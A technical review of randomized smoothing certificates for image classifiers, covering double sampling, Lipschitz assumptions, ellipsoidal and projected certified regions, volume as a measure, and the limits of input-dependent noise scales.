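In double sampling randomized smoothing, Li and colleagues measure how often the base classifier returns class A under a second kind of noise, still centred on x. The smoothed classifier still uses the original noise, so its predictions don't change. They use the second measurement only to rule out base classifiers that don't match it.

Let P be the original noise, Q the second noise, and P_A and Q_A the probabilities of class A under each. For a perturbation δ, the worst case is the solution of

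minimise E_P[f(ε + δ)], subject to E_P[f(ε)] = P_A and E_Q[f(ε)] = Q_A,

where f(ε) is between 0 and 1 and stands for the base classifier's response to x + ε. The worst region contains the points where

p(ε − δ) < λ₁p(ε) + λ₂q(ε),

with p and q for the two noise densities. A computer finds the weights λ₁ and λ₂ that reproduce P_A and Q_A, and then checks whether the worst case stays above one half. Because both distributions look the same in every direction, one direction of δ is enough for the ℓ2 radius.

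In practice, sampling gives an interval for each probability, and Li and colleagues prove how to find the least favourable pair within the two intervals. They also account for numerical integration error, so rounding can't make the certificate too large.

For two classes, one extra measurement, rather than an infinite list of derivatives, could in principle be enough to find the exact radius. Suppose Q produced noise only inside class A's decision region and covered all of it. Then Q_A would be 1, and the probability of that region under P would equal P_A, so no other decision region could fit both measurements. But constructing such a Q requires knowing the decision region in advance.

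It is more practical to measure short perturbations separately from long ones. If only the long perturbations cause errors, the base classifier can't be a half-space, because a half-space would also make errors under some short ones. Ordinary Gaussian noise suits this comparison poorly because in high dimensions nearly all of it has about the same length. On CIFAR-10, the length varies by only about 1.3 per cent around σ√d.

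Li and colleagues therefore use a generalised Gaussian, with density proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), where σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

The factor ‖ε‖^(−2k) makes short perturbations more common, and σ′ keeps the average squared length the same. With the CIFAR-10 setting, k = 1530, the length varies by about 20 per cent. On ImageNet, Q is the same distribution cut off beyond a length T. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a cut-off worked less well, Q has the same shape as P but a smaller scale.

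### When does the radius grow with dimension?

The main theorem of Li and colleagues assumes "concentration": the base classifier returns the right class for practically every perturbation shorter than T, where T is the length that ordinary Gaussian noise stays below with some fixed probability. If this holds and d is large enough, double sampling with generalised Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

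0.02σ√d.

That would be about 7.8σ for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image with three colour channels. An ℓ2 radius that grows like √d also gives an ℓ∞ radius that no longer shrinks with dimension. Li and colleagues prove that no certificate for ordinary Gaussian smoothing can grow at this rate under the same assumption, so the generalised noise is necessary.

However, this assumption is very strong. In high dimensions T is close to σ√d, so the theorem assumes a practically constant label out to σ√d to prove a constant smoothed label out to one fiftieth of that distance. For a mid-grey image with σ = 0.5, the ball of radius σ√d contains every valid image, and a useful classifier can't return one class for practically all of them.

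A real network can return the right class for nearly all *random* perturbations of that length, because random directions rarely lead to a meaningful image of something else. Li and colleagues tested this on 89 correctly classified ImageNet images, with 1,000 random perturbations at each length. For most images, the share of correct answers stayed near 1 up to some length and then fell quickly to near 0. This supports an approximate form of concentration, but 1,000 samples can't rule out exceptions. When they allow for the sampling error in Q_A, the radius's growth with dimension slows quickly, though the radius remains above the standard one.

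### Results and reproduction of double sampling

Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Double sampling drew 50,000 from each distribution and split α equally between the two bounds. The table shows results for networks trained on generalised Gaussian noise without further refinements. The first two columns of results give certified accuracy for the best of three noise scales, and the last gives the average certified radius at σ = 1.0. Each cell lists the standard certificate first and double sampling second.

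| Images | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.4 → 89.8 per cent | 25.5 → 34.1 per cent | 1.550 → 1.629 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.9 → 20.6 per cent | 4.1 → 6.4 per cent | 0.447 → 0.469 |
| ImageNet | 33.2 → 35.3 per cent | 13.7 → 18.7 per cent | 0.677 → 0.750 |

With two stronger training methods included, the average radius rose by 3.6 to 10.8 per cent. These ℓ2 gains are clearer than those of the first-order certificate, and they took fewer copies to achieve.

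The gain was much larger, roughly a doubling of the radius, for an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues had trained on ordinary Gaussian noise. Training on the generalised noise raised the standard radius but weakened the concentration that double sampling relies on. Li and colleagues suggest designing a training method that preserves this concentration.

All these comparisons use generalised Gaussian noise for both certificates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, strong training and the standard certificate together match or slightly outperform double sampling. So double sampling proves more about a given smoothed classifier, but someone free to choose the noise might gain nothing from it.

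*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a reproduction study, supports both conclusions. It repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times with the original code but left out ImageNet for lack of computing power. Certifying one CIFAR-10 model took more than 25 hours, and sometimes more than 65. The study reports agreement within 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but its table contains larger differences. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, one of the stronger training methods gave 60.5 per cent, where Li and colleagues reported 64.7. Most of the other figures are close to the originals, and many are slightly higher.

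Its most useful addition is a direct comparison of the two kinds of noise. These are the average certified radii on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and plain noise training.

| Noise | Standard certificate | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Gaussian | 0.435 | 0.467 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 0.503 | 0.496 |

The study made the same comparison for nine combinations of training methods. In all nine, ordinary noise with the standard certificate gave a larger average radius than generalised noise with double sampling. Under ordinary noise, double sampling was slightly worse than the standard certificate every time. An added measurement can't shrink the certificate when the probabilities are known exactly, but here they were estimated, and the second measurement used half of the copies and half of α while adding little information.

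### Assuming a Lipschitz base classifier

Delattre and colleagues rule out worst cases by assuming that the base classifier's output changes only gradually, instead of by taking a measurement. This excludes the half-space worst case, in which the base classifier switches abruptly from one class to another.

For this to make sense, the base classifier must return a probability for each class instead of a single label, since a label always jumps at a boundary. The smoothed classifier then averages these probabilities over the noise. Suppose that the base classifier's probability for class A never changes by more than L times the distance moved. The steepest smoothed probability now comes from a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/L. If the ramp starts at s₀, measured from the input, its average under the noise is

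p = 1 − L ∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, with s running from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L.

This equation determines s₀ from the measured p. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) can then change by at most

K = L[Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)] / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

per unit of distance, and the one-class radius is

R = Φ⁻¹(p)/K,

where K is the largest value within a distance ρ of the input. As L grows, the ramp becomes a step, K approaches 1/σ, and R returns to the standard radius.

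A ramp is the average of many steps whose positions are spread evenly over a distance of 1/L. It therefore acts much like extra noise with variance 1/(12L²), and the standard radius increases by a factor of roughly

√(1 + 1/(12L²σ²)).

So the assumption helps much only when L times σ is small. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the values Delattre and colleagues use for illustration, the radius at p = 0.9 rises from 0.154 to about 0.177. With σ = 0.5 and the same L, the gain would be about 1 per cent.

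Finding a valid L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a guaranteed bound, but it is often too large to be useful. Delattre and colleagues compared such bounds with estimates found by searching for steep places within 0.15 of an input. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise at σ = 0.5, the estimate was 19 and the guaranteed bound was about 10 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, the estimate was 4.8 and the bound was 6.

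A search can miss the steepest place, so its estimate isn't a guarantee. The derivation also needs a limit on steepness wherever the noise lands, and the search covers too small a region to provide one. With σ = 0.12, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 6.7 from the original, far outside the searched ball of radius 0.15. The guaranteed bound of 6 for LiResNet does hold wherever the noise lands, and at σ = 0.12 and p = 0.9 it would still enlarge the radius by about 8 per cent.

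Delattre and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a LiResNet, σ = 0.12 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The resulting accuracy curve lies closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard certificate does. Because they estimated the local constant L and set ρ to zero, they present the curve as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not as a certificate. Setting ρ to zero seems harmless if L is valid everywhere, because K is smaller at the lower probabilities on the way to the boundary. The estimated L is the more serious problem. Delattre and colleagues add that attacking the smoothed classifier directly would probably lower the accuracy under attack, narrowing the gap.

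### What each method assumes and samples

The three approaches obtain their extra information at different costs.

| Method | Assumption needed for a valid certificate | What one samples | Gain in the ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order certificate | None beyond the standard ones | Votes, used for p_A and the gradient's length; 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet | Marginal |
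| Double sampling | None beyond the standard ones | Votes under two noise distributions; 50,000 copies from each | 3.6 to 10.8 per cent on average with generalised noise; none with ordinary Gaussian noise in the reproduction |
| Lipschitz base classifier | A proven limit L on how fast the base classifier's probabilities change | Class probabilities under one noise distribution; 10,000 copies | About 8 per cent for LiResNet at σ = 0.12 and p = 0.9; almost none when Lσ is large |

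Concentration isn't in the second column because double sampling is valid without it. If the network's errors are spread evenly over short and long perturbations, the second measurement adds little. But a wrong value of L can make the certified radius too large, and more sampling wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The first two methods also treat the network as a black box, as randomized smoothing does, whereas proving L requires access to the network's weights. They could be combined, since the general problem formulated by Li and colleagues can include gradients, second noise distributions and nearby probabilities together. Each added measurement would need a share of the noisy copies and of α, which would loosen the bounds on all the others, so it would have to rule out enough base classifiers to make up for that loss.

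## Can the certified region have a better shape than a ball?

A certified ball around an input cannot extend past the nearest change of label, even if the label stays constant much further away in other directions. Smoothing with anisotropic noise, whose scale differs between directions, instead certifies an ellipsoid, which can extend further in some directions than in others. The ellipsoid often has a far larger volume than the ball, but there is less reason to expect its shortest semi-axis to exceed the ball's radius. An attacker who is free to choose a direction will choose the one along that shortest semi-axis.

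### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Let the noise have covariance σ²Σ, where Σ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. This noise equals Σ^(1/2)η, where η is isotropic noise with scale σ. If Σ is diagonal, each pixel has its own noise scale, σ times the square root of its diagonal entry.

Now measure positions in new coordinates, u = Σ^(−1/2)z, and let f̃(u) be the label that the base classifier f gives to the image at u. For every noise sample,

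f(x + Σ^(1/2)η) = f̃(Σ^(−1/2)x + η).

Smoothing f with the shaped noise is therefore the same as smoothing f̃ with isotropic noise, and p_A has the same value in both cases. By the standard theorem, the label is constant for every change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in the new coordinates. A perturbation δ of the original image becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ there, and its length is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The certificate therefore covers all perturbations with

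√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

These perturbations fill an ellipsoid whose semi-axes point along the eigenvectors of Σ. The semi-axis for an eigenvalue λ has length σ√λ Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the shortest of these lengths is the certified ℓ2 radius. No larger ellipsoid of this shape follows from p_A alone, because a half-space in the new coordinates is also a half-space in the old ones. The derivation assumes that Σ does not change with the input.

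*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra et al., 2021) reaches the same ellipsoid by showing that Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1-Lipschitz when distance is measured in units of the noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) uses the change of coordinates, which also works for other noise distributions and norms. For Gaussian noise the two formulas are identical, although the second paper describes its certificates as tighter than Lipschitz-based ones.

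### An ellipse in two dimensions

Suppose class A fills the rectangle where z₁ lies between −1 and 1 and z₂ lies between −4 and 4, and another class fills the rest of the plane. The input is at the centre. The noise scale along z₁ is 0.5, as in the slab example, and the scale along z₂ varies.

| Noise scale along z₁ and z₂ | p_A | Semi-axes | Certified area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.845 and 0.845 | 2.24 |
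| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.845 and 1.690 | 4.48 |
| 0.5 and 2.0 | 0.911 | 0.674 and 2.695 | 5.70 |

Doubling the noise along the rectangle's length doubles the certified area and hardly changes p_A, because the ends of the rectangle are still four standard deviations away. Doubling it again pushes some noisy copies past the ends, which lowers p_A. The area still grows, to about two and a half times that of the circle, but the shorter semi-axis falls from 0.845 to 0.674. Maximising area would select this last ellipse, although it gives a weaker guarantee against an attacker who moves along z₁.

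Extra noise along z₂ cannot lengthen the shorter semi-axis in this example. Anisotropic noise is equivalent to isotropic noise at its smallest scale plus extra noise in the other directions. A classical result on Gaussian probabilities shows that extra noise cannot raise p_A if A's decision region is convex and symmetric about the input. Extra noise also cannot raise p_A if the region is a half-space that contains the input. So shaping the noise can enlarge the ball only where the decision region is irregular enough for extra noise to raise p_A.

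### Maximising the volume for each image

Eiras and colleagues measure an ellipsoid's size by its proxy radius, the geometric mean of its semi-axes, which equals the radius of a ball with the same volume. Their method, ANCER, chooses a noise scale for every pixel of every image to maximise the proxy radius. It also requires the shortest semi-axis to be at least as long as the radius from the best isotropic noise for that image. An ellipsoid that meets this condition contains the isotropic ball, and they call it a superior certificate.

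The search solves a relaxed version of this problem. It starts from the best isotropic noise it has found and takes 100 steps, using 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The standard certification procedure then runs with the chosen noise. It draws new samples, which avoids the selection effect that may inflate transitivity certificates. Since each image gets its own noise, ANCER has to store earlier certificates and abstain where two of them overlap.

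The table gives average certified radii for the whole CIFAR-10 test set and for 500 ImageNet images, counting misclassified images as zero.

| Images and training method | Fixed σ | Isotropic, σ chosen per image | ANCER, shortest semi-axis | ANCER, proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain noise | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.834 | 1.011 | 1.224 | 1.573 |
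| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.970 | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, plain noise | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 1.287 | 1.428 | 1.807 | 1.965 |

On ImageNet the average proxy radius is only about 9 per cent larger than the average shortest semi-axis, so these ellipsoids are close to round. Most of the gain comes from a larger ball, whose radius is 27 to 47 per cent larger than with isotropic noise chosen per image. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious why maximising volume should enlarge the ball.

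The larger ball could be due to irregular decision regions or to an isotropic search that misses the best σ. The MACER networks give some evidence for the second explanation. At radius 1.5, the isotropic search certified 17 per cent of images, while the fixed noise scale certified 24 per cent, even though the search could have kept that scale. ANCER certified 15 per cent. Giving the isotropic search as many extra steps as ANCER gets would show how much of the larger ball is due to shape.

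For the ℓ1 norm, ANCER uses uniform noise with a separate width λᵢ for each pixel and certifies every perturbation δ for which the sum of |δᵢ|/λᵢ is at most p_A − p_B. On ImageNet, the average ℓ1 radius hardly changed, from 0.729 to 0.730, while the proxy radius doubled to 1.513. In this case, nearly all of the gain came from the region's shape, which includes perturbations outside the ball.

### Discarding directions the data barely use

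Photographs vary much more in some directions of pixel space than in others. In CIFAR-10, the first 620 of the 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, account for 99 per cent of the variance. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, therefore keep only each image's coordinates along the first p components. They add isotropic noise to these p coordinates, reconstruct an image from them and classify it with a network fine-tuned on such reconstructions.

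Write U for the matrix whose columns are the retained directions. A perturbation δ affects the classifier only through Uᵀδ, so a standard radius R in the p-dimensional space certifies every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder with radius R in the retained directions and no limit in the others, like an ellipsoid with some axes stretched to infinity. The standard theorem applies directly because the projection is the same for every input and is part of the classifier.

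The cylinder has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of valid images, which has side 1 and is centred on the origin. They bound this part from below using Jeffrey Vaaler's 1979 theorem that any k-dimensional flat slice through the centre of the cube has a k-dimensional volume of at least 1. A slice that misses the centre has a volume of at least (1 − 2t)ᵏ, where t is the smallest value that the largest absolute coordinate takes on the slice.

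For an image x, the relevant slice consists of all points with the same projection as x, and k = d − p. Moving up to R in the retained directions changes no coordinate by more than R, so t rises to at most t + R. Multiplying the bound for the slices by the volume of a p-dimensional ball gives

V ≥ [π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1)] Rᵖ (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The bound shrinks when R is large, but any smaller radius is also certified, so one can use the radius that maximises it. That radius is p(1 − 2t)/(2d), or R if R is smaller.

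With p = 450, the value used for CIFAR-10, the best radius is at most 0.073, so an image with R = 0.1 and one with R = 1.0 get the same volume bound if they have the same t. The reported volumes therefore give almost no information about robustness in the retained directions.

The figures below are median volumes for correctly classified images, as powers of ten. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, p was 150.

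| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8 per cent | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4 per cent | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| Standard smoothing | 87.8 per cent | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6 per cent | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| ANCER without stored certificates | 87.4 per cent | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2 per cent | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |

On CIFAR-10, the projected method beats ANCER by 706 orders of magnitude, which over 3,072 dimensions is a factor of 1.7 in the proxy radius. On SVHN, the difference is 2,453 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 6.3. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the radii in the projected space are similar to those of standard smoothing in the full space. So the method offers about the same protection as standard smoothing against an attacker who stays within the retained directions.

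They answer that the discarded directions matter because ordinary networks are vulnerable in them. They attacked a network trained with noise at σ = 0.15, restricting the perturbations to the low-variance directions. This attack needed about four times as much change per pixel to succeed about as often as an unrestricted one. Random noise of the same size did much less damage. So the cylinder removes a real weakness, though an attacker who isn't restricted to these directions can succeed with smaller changes.

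### Using the model's symmetries

In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) study classifiers for point clouds (sets of points in space, such as laser scans) that by design return the same label when the whole cloud is shifted or rotated. They prove that isotropic smoothing preserves this invariance. Transitivity then enlarges the certificate, because any perturbed cloud that can be shifted or rotated into the certified ball has the same label as the original.

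For shifts, this means subtracting the average displacement of all the points before measuring the perturbation. If 1,000 points each move by 0.01 in the same direction, the perturbation has a length of 0.316 by the usual measure but zero by the new one. If a single point moves by 0.3, subtracting the average makes almost no difference. The certified region is again a cylinder with infinite volume, and it still has the standard radius. For rotations, one first rotates the perturbed cloud to match the original as closely as possible.

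Knowing the symmetry could in principle give a larger certificate than this, because it also rules out base classifiers without that symmetry. Schuchardt and Günnemann solve the resulting worst-case problem. For shifts, the cylinder is already the best possible certificate, but for rotations a larger one always exists. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and a tiny two-dimensional cloud of norm 0.01, the standard certificate covers changes of scale up to length 0.4, and the best one covers them up to 0.73. The noise in this example is much larger than the cloud, and a rotation-invariant model's output doesn't depend on the direction in which the noise has pushed the points.

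The average norm of the point clouds was 10.67 for a version of MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models of objects, and accuracy stayed above 50 per cent only when σ was much smaller than these norms. In one experiment with σ = 0.1, Schuchardt and Günnemann applied random perturbations of length 0.1 to the clouds and then rotated them. The standard certificate covered almost none of the results once the rotation reached 2 degrees, whereas the symmetry-based ones were almost unaffected up to 10 degrees. No perturbed cloud needed the more elaborate certificate, so the simple version gives nearly all the practical benefit as long as the model's symmetry is exact.

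### Learning a noise pattern

Hong and colleagues test three ways of choosing the noise scale for each pixel. The simplest is a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image than at the edges. The second is a pattern that a small network learns once for a whole dataset. The most flexible uses a network to compute a new pattern from each image, along with an offset that is added to every noisy copy. They test on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies per image.

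The results for the dataset-wide pattern fit the rectangle example. Hong and colleagues found that certified accuracy improved only modestly when measured by radius but greatly when measured by proxy radius, which they call the Alternative Lebesgue Measure. They explain that the network can put less noise on the important pixels and more on the rest, which raises the average noise scale but not the smallest. The fixed pattern reduced performance on CIFAR-10 and increased the radius slightly on the other datasets.

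Choosing the noise per image gave much larger gains, even when measured by radius. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 2.25 was 65 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison, which is the 182.6 per cent relative improvement quoted in the abstract. On ImageNet, the figures at radius 3.5 were 38 and 19 per cent, although ANCER did better at radii up to 1.5.

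Much of this gain may not come from shape. The certificate keeps the noise and offset computed from the clean image, whereas a system that received a perturbed image would compute new ones. Hong and colleagues observed that the network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise. Such a network could shift every image towards a typical example of the class it infers, which would raise p_A and the certified radius without making that inference any harder to change. The fixed and dataset-wide patterns don't have this problem, and they increase the radius only slightly.

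### Shaping the noise by nearest neighbours

The most recent method, from Niazi, Anani and colleagues' *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), is meant to certify robustness to natural variation, such as a slightly different smile, rather than to attacks. For each input, it finds the 500 nearest neighbours in the training data and uses their covariance as Σ. The noise is then strong in directions in which similar images differ and absent in the others.

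They prove that this ellipsoid approaches an ideal one, aligned with the surface on which the data lie, as the number of neighbours grows, provided the neighbours stay close to the input. Too few neighbours make the estimated covariance unreliable, and too many cover a noticeably curved part of the surface. In their tests, between 250 and 750 neighbours generally worked best. The guarantee would hold for any fixed Σ, however well the ellipsoid fits the data.

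Five hundred neighbours can span at most 500 directions, but the face images in the main experiment have 150,528 dimensions. The certified region lies entirely within those few directions, so its ℓ2 radius in the full space is zero, and changing a single pixel would almost certainly move an image outside it. Projected smoothing, by contrast, certifies changes of any size in the directions it discards.

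The main results compare this method with isotropic smoothing at the same σ. For a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, certified accuracy at any positive radius was 86 per cent at σ = 1, against 45 per cent for isotropic noise. But the isotropic noise was much larger at that σ, with a typical length of 388, against 60 for the shaped noise. Under the isotropic noise, the smoothed classifier predicted "no smile" for nearly every image, so the 45 per cent mostly reflects how many of the test faces weren't smiling.

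Niazi and colleagues include fairer comparisons in an appendix. In one, the isotropic noise has the same typical length as the shaped noise. In another, it is also confined to the same 500 directions, with an equal scale in each. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent.

| σ of the shaped noise | Isotropic, same σ | Isotropic, same length | Same length and directions, equal scales | Shaped noise |
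|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2.0 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

At σ = 0.5, matching the length removes 35 points of the shaped noise's apparent 46-point lead. At σ = 1.0, it removes only 2 of 41 points, and restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions accounts for another 35. Fitting the scale of the noise to the variance in each direction adds 2 to 4 points in the last three rows.

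These last differences are very uncertain because the test used only 100 images. A lead of 4 points is four images, and even if no image changed in the opposite direction, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in eight. Niazi and colleagues did repeat the equal-σ comparison with up to 1,000 images, and the large gap remained.

The certificates also used only 100 noisy copies per image, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most 1.5σ in the new coordinates. At σ = 1, this corresponds to a typical semi-axis of about 4 in each of the 500 directions. Isotropic noise of the same length has a scale of 0.156 and can certify a radius of at most 0.23, but in all 150,528 directions. The two methods certify different regions, so higher certified accuracy for one doesn't mean it is more robust overall.

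The same caution applies to the other tasks, for which Niazi and colleagues report results at equal σ. In one task, they added noise to a sparse list of concepts that a network had extracted from ImageNet photographs. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.8 per cent with shaped noise and zero with isotropic noise. For one photograph at σ = 1, isotropic noise moved this representation by 90.27, while shaped noise moved it by 5.15.

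The certificate also holds the covariance fixed at the value estimated around x. A perturbed input would have somewhat different neighbours and therefore different noise, so the guarantee applies to a classifier that keeps using the noise chosen for x.

### Is volume a good measure?

Pfrommer and colleagues call volume the natural measure for regions that aren't balls. In high dimensions, however, small changes in most directions can affect volume far more than large changes in a few. If one axis of a ball in 3,072 dimensions is halved and all the others are lengthened by 0.1 per cent, the volume becomes about eleven times as large, but an attacker who knows the short direction needs to move only half as far to leave the region.

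Defenders of these methods reply that the shortest direction may not be the one that matters. Eiras and colleagues point out that often only a few directions within a reasonably small ball lead to another class, and that an ℓ2 radius gives no information about the rest. Hong and colleagues present volume as a supplement to the radius, not as a guarantee in its own right. Niazi and colleagues argue that isotropic certificates needlessly cover changes that never occur in real data.

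This reply is reasonable if the change is accidental or an attacker can't choose its direction freely, but even then volume is the wrong measure, because it weights every direction equally, whether or not the data ever vary in it. Most of the volume that projected smoothing adds comes from directions that contain around 1 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10. Niazi and colleagues designed their ellipsoids to follow natural variation, yet these ellipsoids have zero volume in the full space. For accidental changes, a more useful measure would be how often a realistic change stays inside the certified region.

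With the containment test of Eiras and colleagues, we don't have to choose between these views. If a new region contains the old ball and both classifiers give the right label, the new certificate is at least as good against any attacker. In the rectangle example, the ellipse with noise scales of 0.5 and 1.0 fails this test by less than 0.001, and the one with scales of 0.5 and 2.0 fails clearly. The cylinders for shift-invariant models always pass. Cylinders from projected smoothing pass whenever the radius in the projected space is at least the standard radius. The neighbour-based ellipsoids never pass because they have no thickness in most directions.

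## When can certificates from differently smoothed classifiers be joined?

Transitivity works only when both certified balls describe the same smoothed classifier. Input-dependent smoothing breaks this condition because it chooses the noise separately for each input. The problem affects even a single ball, because the standard radius at x guarantees the label of nearby points only when they are smoothed with x's noise, and the system would smooth each point with the noise chosen for that point.

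A certificate can still hold when the noise scale depends on the input. The scale can vary slowly enough for a modified certificate to hold, but in high dimensions this leaves little room to adapt the noise. The system can also store its answers and stick to them, but this protects only inputs it has already seen. Finally, a second certificate can guarantee that the noise doesn't change near the input, but this reduces the certified radius.

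### Two correct certificates that disagree

In the slab example, class A lies between z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1. Suppose a system uses σ = 2 for an input x at z₁ = 2 and σ = 0.25 for an input x′ at z₁ = 0.7.

At x, the other class gets 76 per cent of the votes, so the standard radius is 2 × 0.70 = 1.40. The ball reaches down to z₁ = 0.60 and includes x′. But at x′, where the noise is much smaller, class A gets 88 per cent of the votes and a certified radius of 0.30. Both calculations are correct. The labels disagree because the certificate at x applies to the classifier smoothed with σ = 2, which the system doesn't use at x′. If it did, class A would get only 36 per cent of the votes there and the labels would agree.

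Súkeník and colleagues give an example in which choosing σ to maximise the radius creates the conflict. One class fills a disc of radius 1 in the plane, and another class fills the rest. For an input 50 units from the disc's centre, the radius keeps growing with σ. At σ = 20 it is already about 77, so the ball covers the entire disc. At the disc's centre, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 keeps σ small and returns the disc's class. If it starts from a σ so large that the surrounding class wins, it increases σ further and gives the wrong label a very large radius.

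### Why the worst case becomes a ball

Let x use noise scale σ₀ and a nearby point x′ use σ₁. As in the derivation of the standard radius, the worst base classifier gives the rival class the points where the noise density around x′ is highest relative to the density around x. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that ratio at a point z is

‖z − x‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x′‖²/(2σ₁²).

If the two scales are equal, the squared terms in z cancel. What remains is linear in z, so the worst region is a half-space. If the scales differ, a squared term survives and the surfaces of equal ratio are spheres. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the rival's worst region is a ball centred at

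x + (x′ − x)σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²),

which lies beyond x′ as seen from x. When σ₁ is larger, the worst region is everything outside a ball whose centre is on the opposite side of x. As the two scales approach each other, the centre moves off to infinity and the sphere flattens into the familiar half-space boundary.

The value of p_A determines the size of the ball, because the rival's region must contain a share 1 − p_A of the noise around x. The point x′ is certified if the same region contains less than half of the noise around x′. The share of a Gaussian inside an off-centre ball has no simple formula, so Súkeník and colleagues compute it numerically from the non-central chi-squared distribution.

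### How dimension limits the noise scale

The difficulty arises even when x′ is almost at x. On CIFAR-10, the length of a noise vector is about 55.4σ, give or take 0.7σ. If p_A = 0.999, then in the worst case the rival class occupies a ball around x that holds the shortest 0.1 per cent of the noise vectors, with a radius of about 53.2σ₀. If x′ uses a noise scale just 5 per cent smaller, its noise vectors are typically 52.6σ₀ long, and about four fifths of them land inside the ball, so the label changes.

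In two dimensions, the lengths of noise vectors vary far more. The ball that holds 0.1 per cent of the noise is so small that σ₁ would have to be 26 times smaller than σ₀ for half of the noise around x′ to fall inside it.

Súkeník and colleagues calculated how small σ₁/σ₀ can be before certification becomes impossible at any distance.

| Images | Dimensions | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
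|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The allowed relative change is roughly √(−ln(1 − p_A)/N), where N is the number of dimensions, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A similar limit applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. The thresholds come from an inequality, so they allow slightly more change than the exact ones. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.999, the exact threshold is about 0.961.

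These are also the limits at zero distance, and they tighten as x′ moves away. A good approximation in high dimensions, which is not in the paper, is that x′ is certified if

(d/σ)² + 2Nε² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)²,

where d is the distance from x to x′ and ε is the relative difference between the noise scales. Moving the cloud and changing its width both make the two distributions easier to tell apart, and the two effects combine like the perpendicular sides of a triangle. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, constant noise certifies a radius of 1.55. To certify a radius of just 1.0 with varying noise, every point within that distance must use a σ within about 3 per cent of the one at x.

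Estimating the runner-up's probability separately doesn't remove the limit. The same calculation applies with p_B in place of 1 − p_A, and there is no reason for p_B to fall as the dimension rises.

### Letting the noise vary slowly

A certificate is still possible if the noise scale has a known maximum rate of change r, so that

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖.

At distance R from x, the noise scale σ₁ then lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). Súkeník and colleagues prove that the worst case worsens as σ₁ moves away from σ₀ in either direction, so it is enough to check the two extremes. The certified radius is the largest R at which the rival class's worst-case probability stays below one half at both.

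This radius cannot exceed the standard radius for the same σ₀ and p_A. The base classifier could still be a half-space, which contains more than half of a Gaussian's mass exactly when it contains the centre, whatever the Gaussian's width. Varying the noise can therefore help only by giving some inputs a better σ₀, and that gain must outweigh the radius lost by using the modified certificate.

The approximation above shows how large the loss is. The radius becomes about

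σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√(1 + 2Nr²σ²).

On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the loss is 0.4 per cent at σ = 0.12, 2 per cent at σ = 0.25 and 7 per cent at σ = 0.5. Doubling r to 0.02 at σ = 0.5 raises the loss to 21 per cent.

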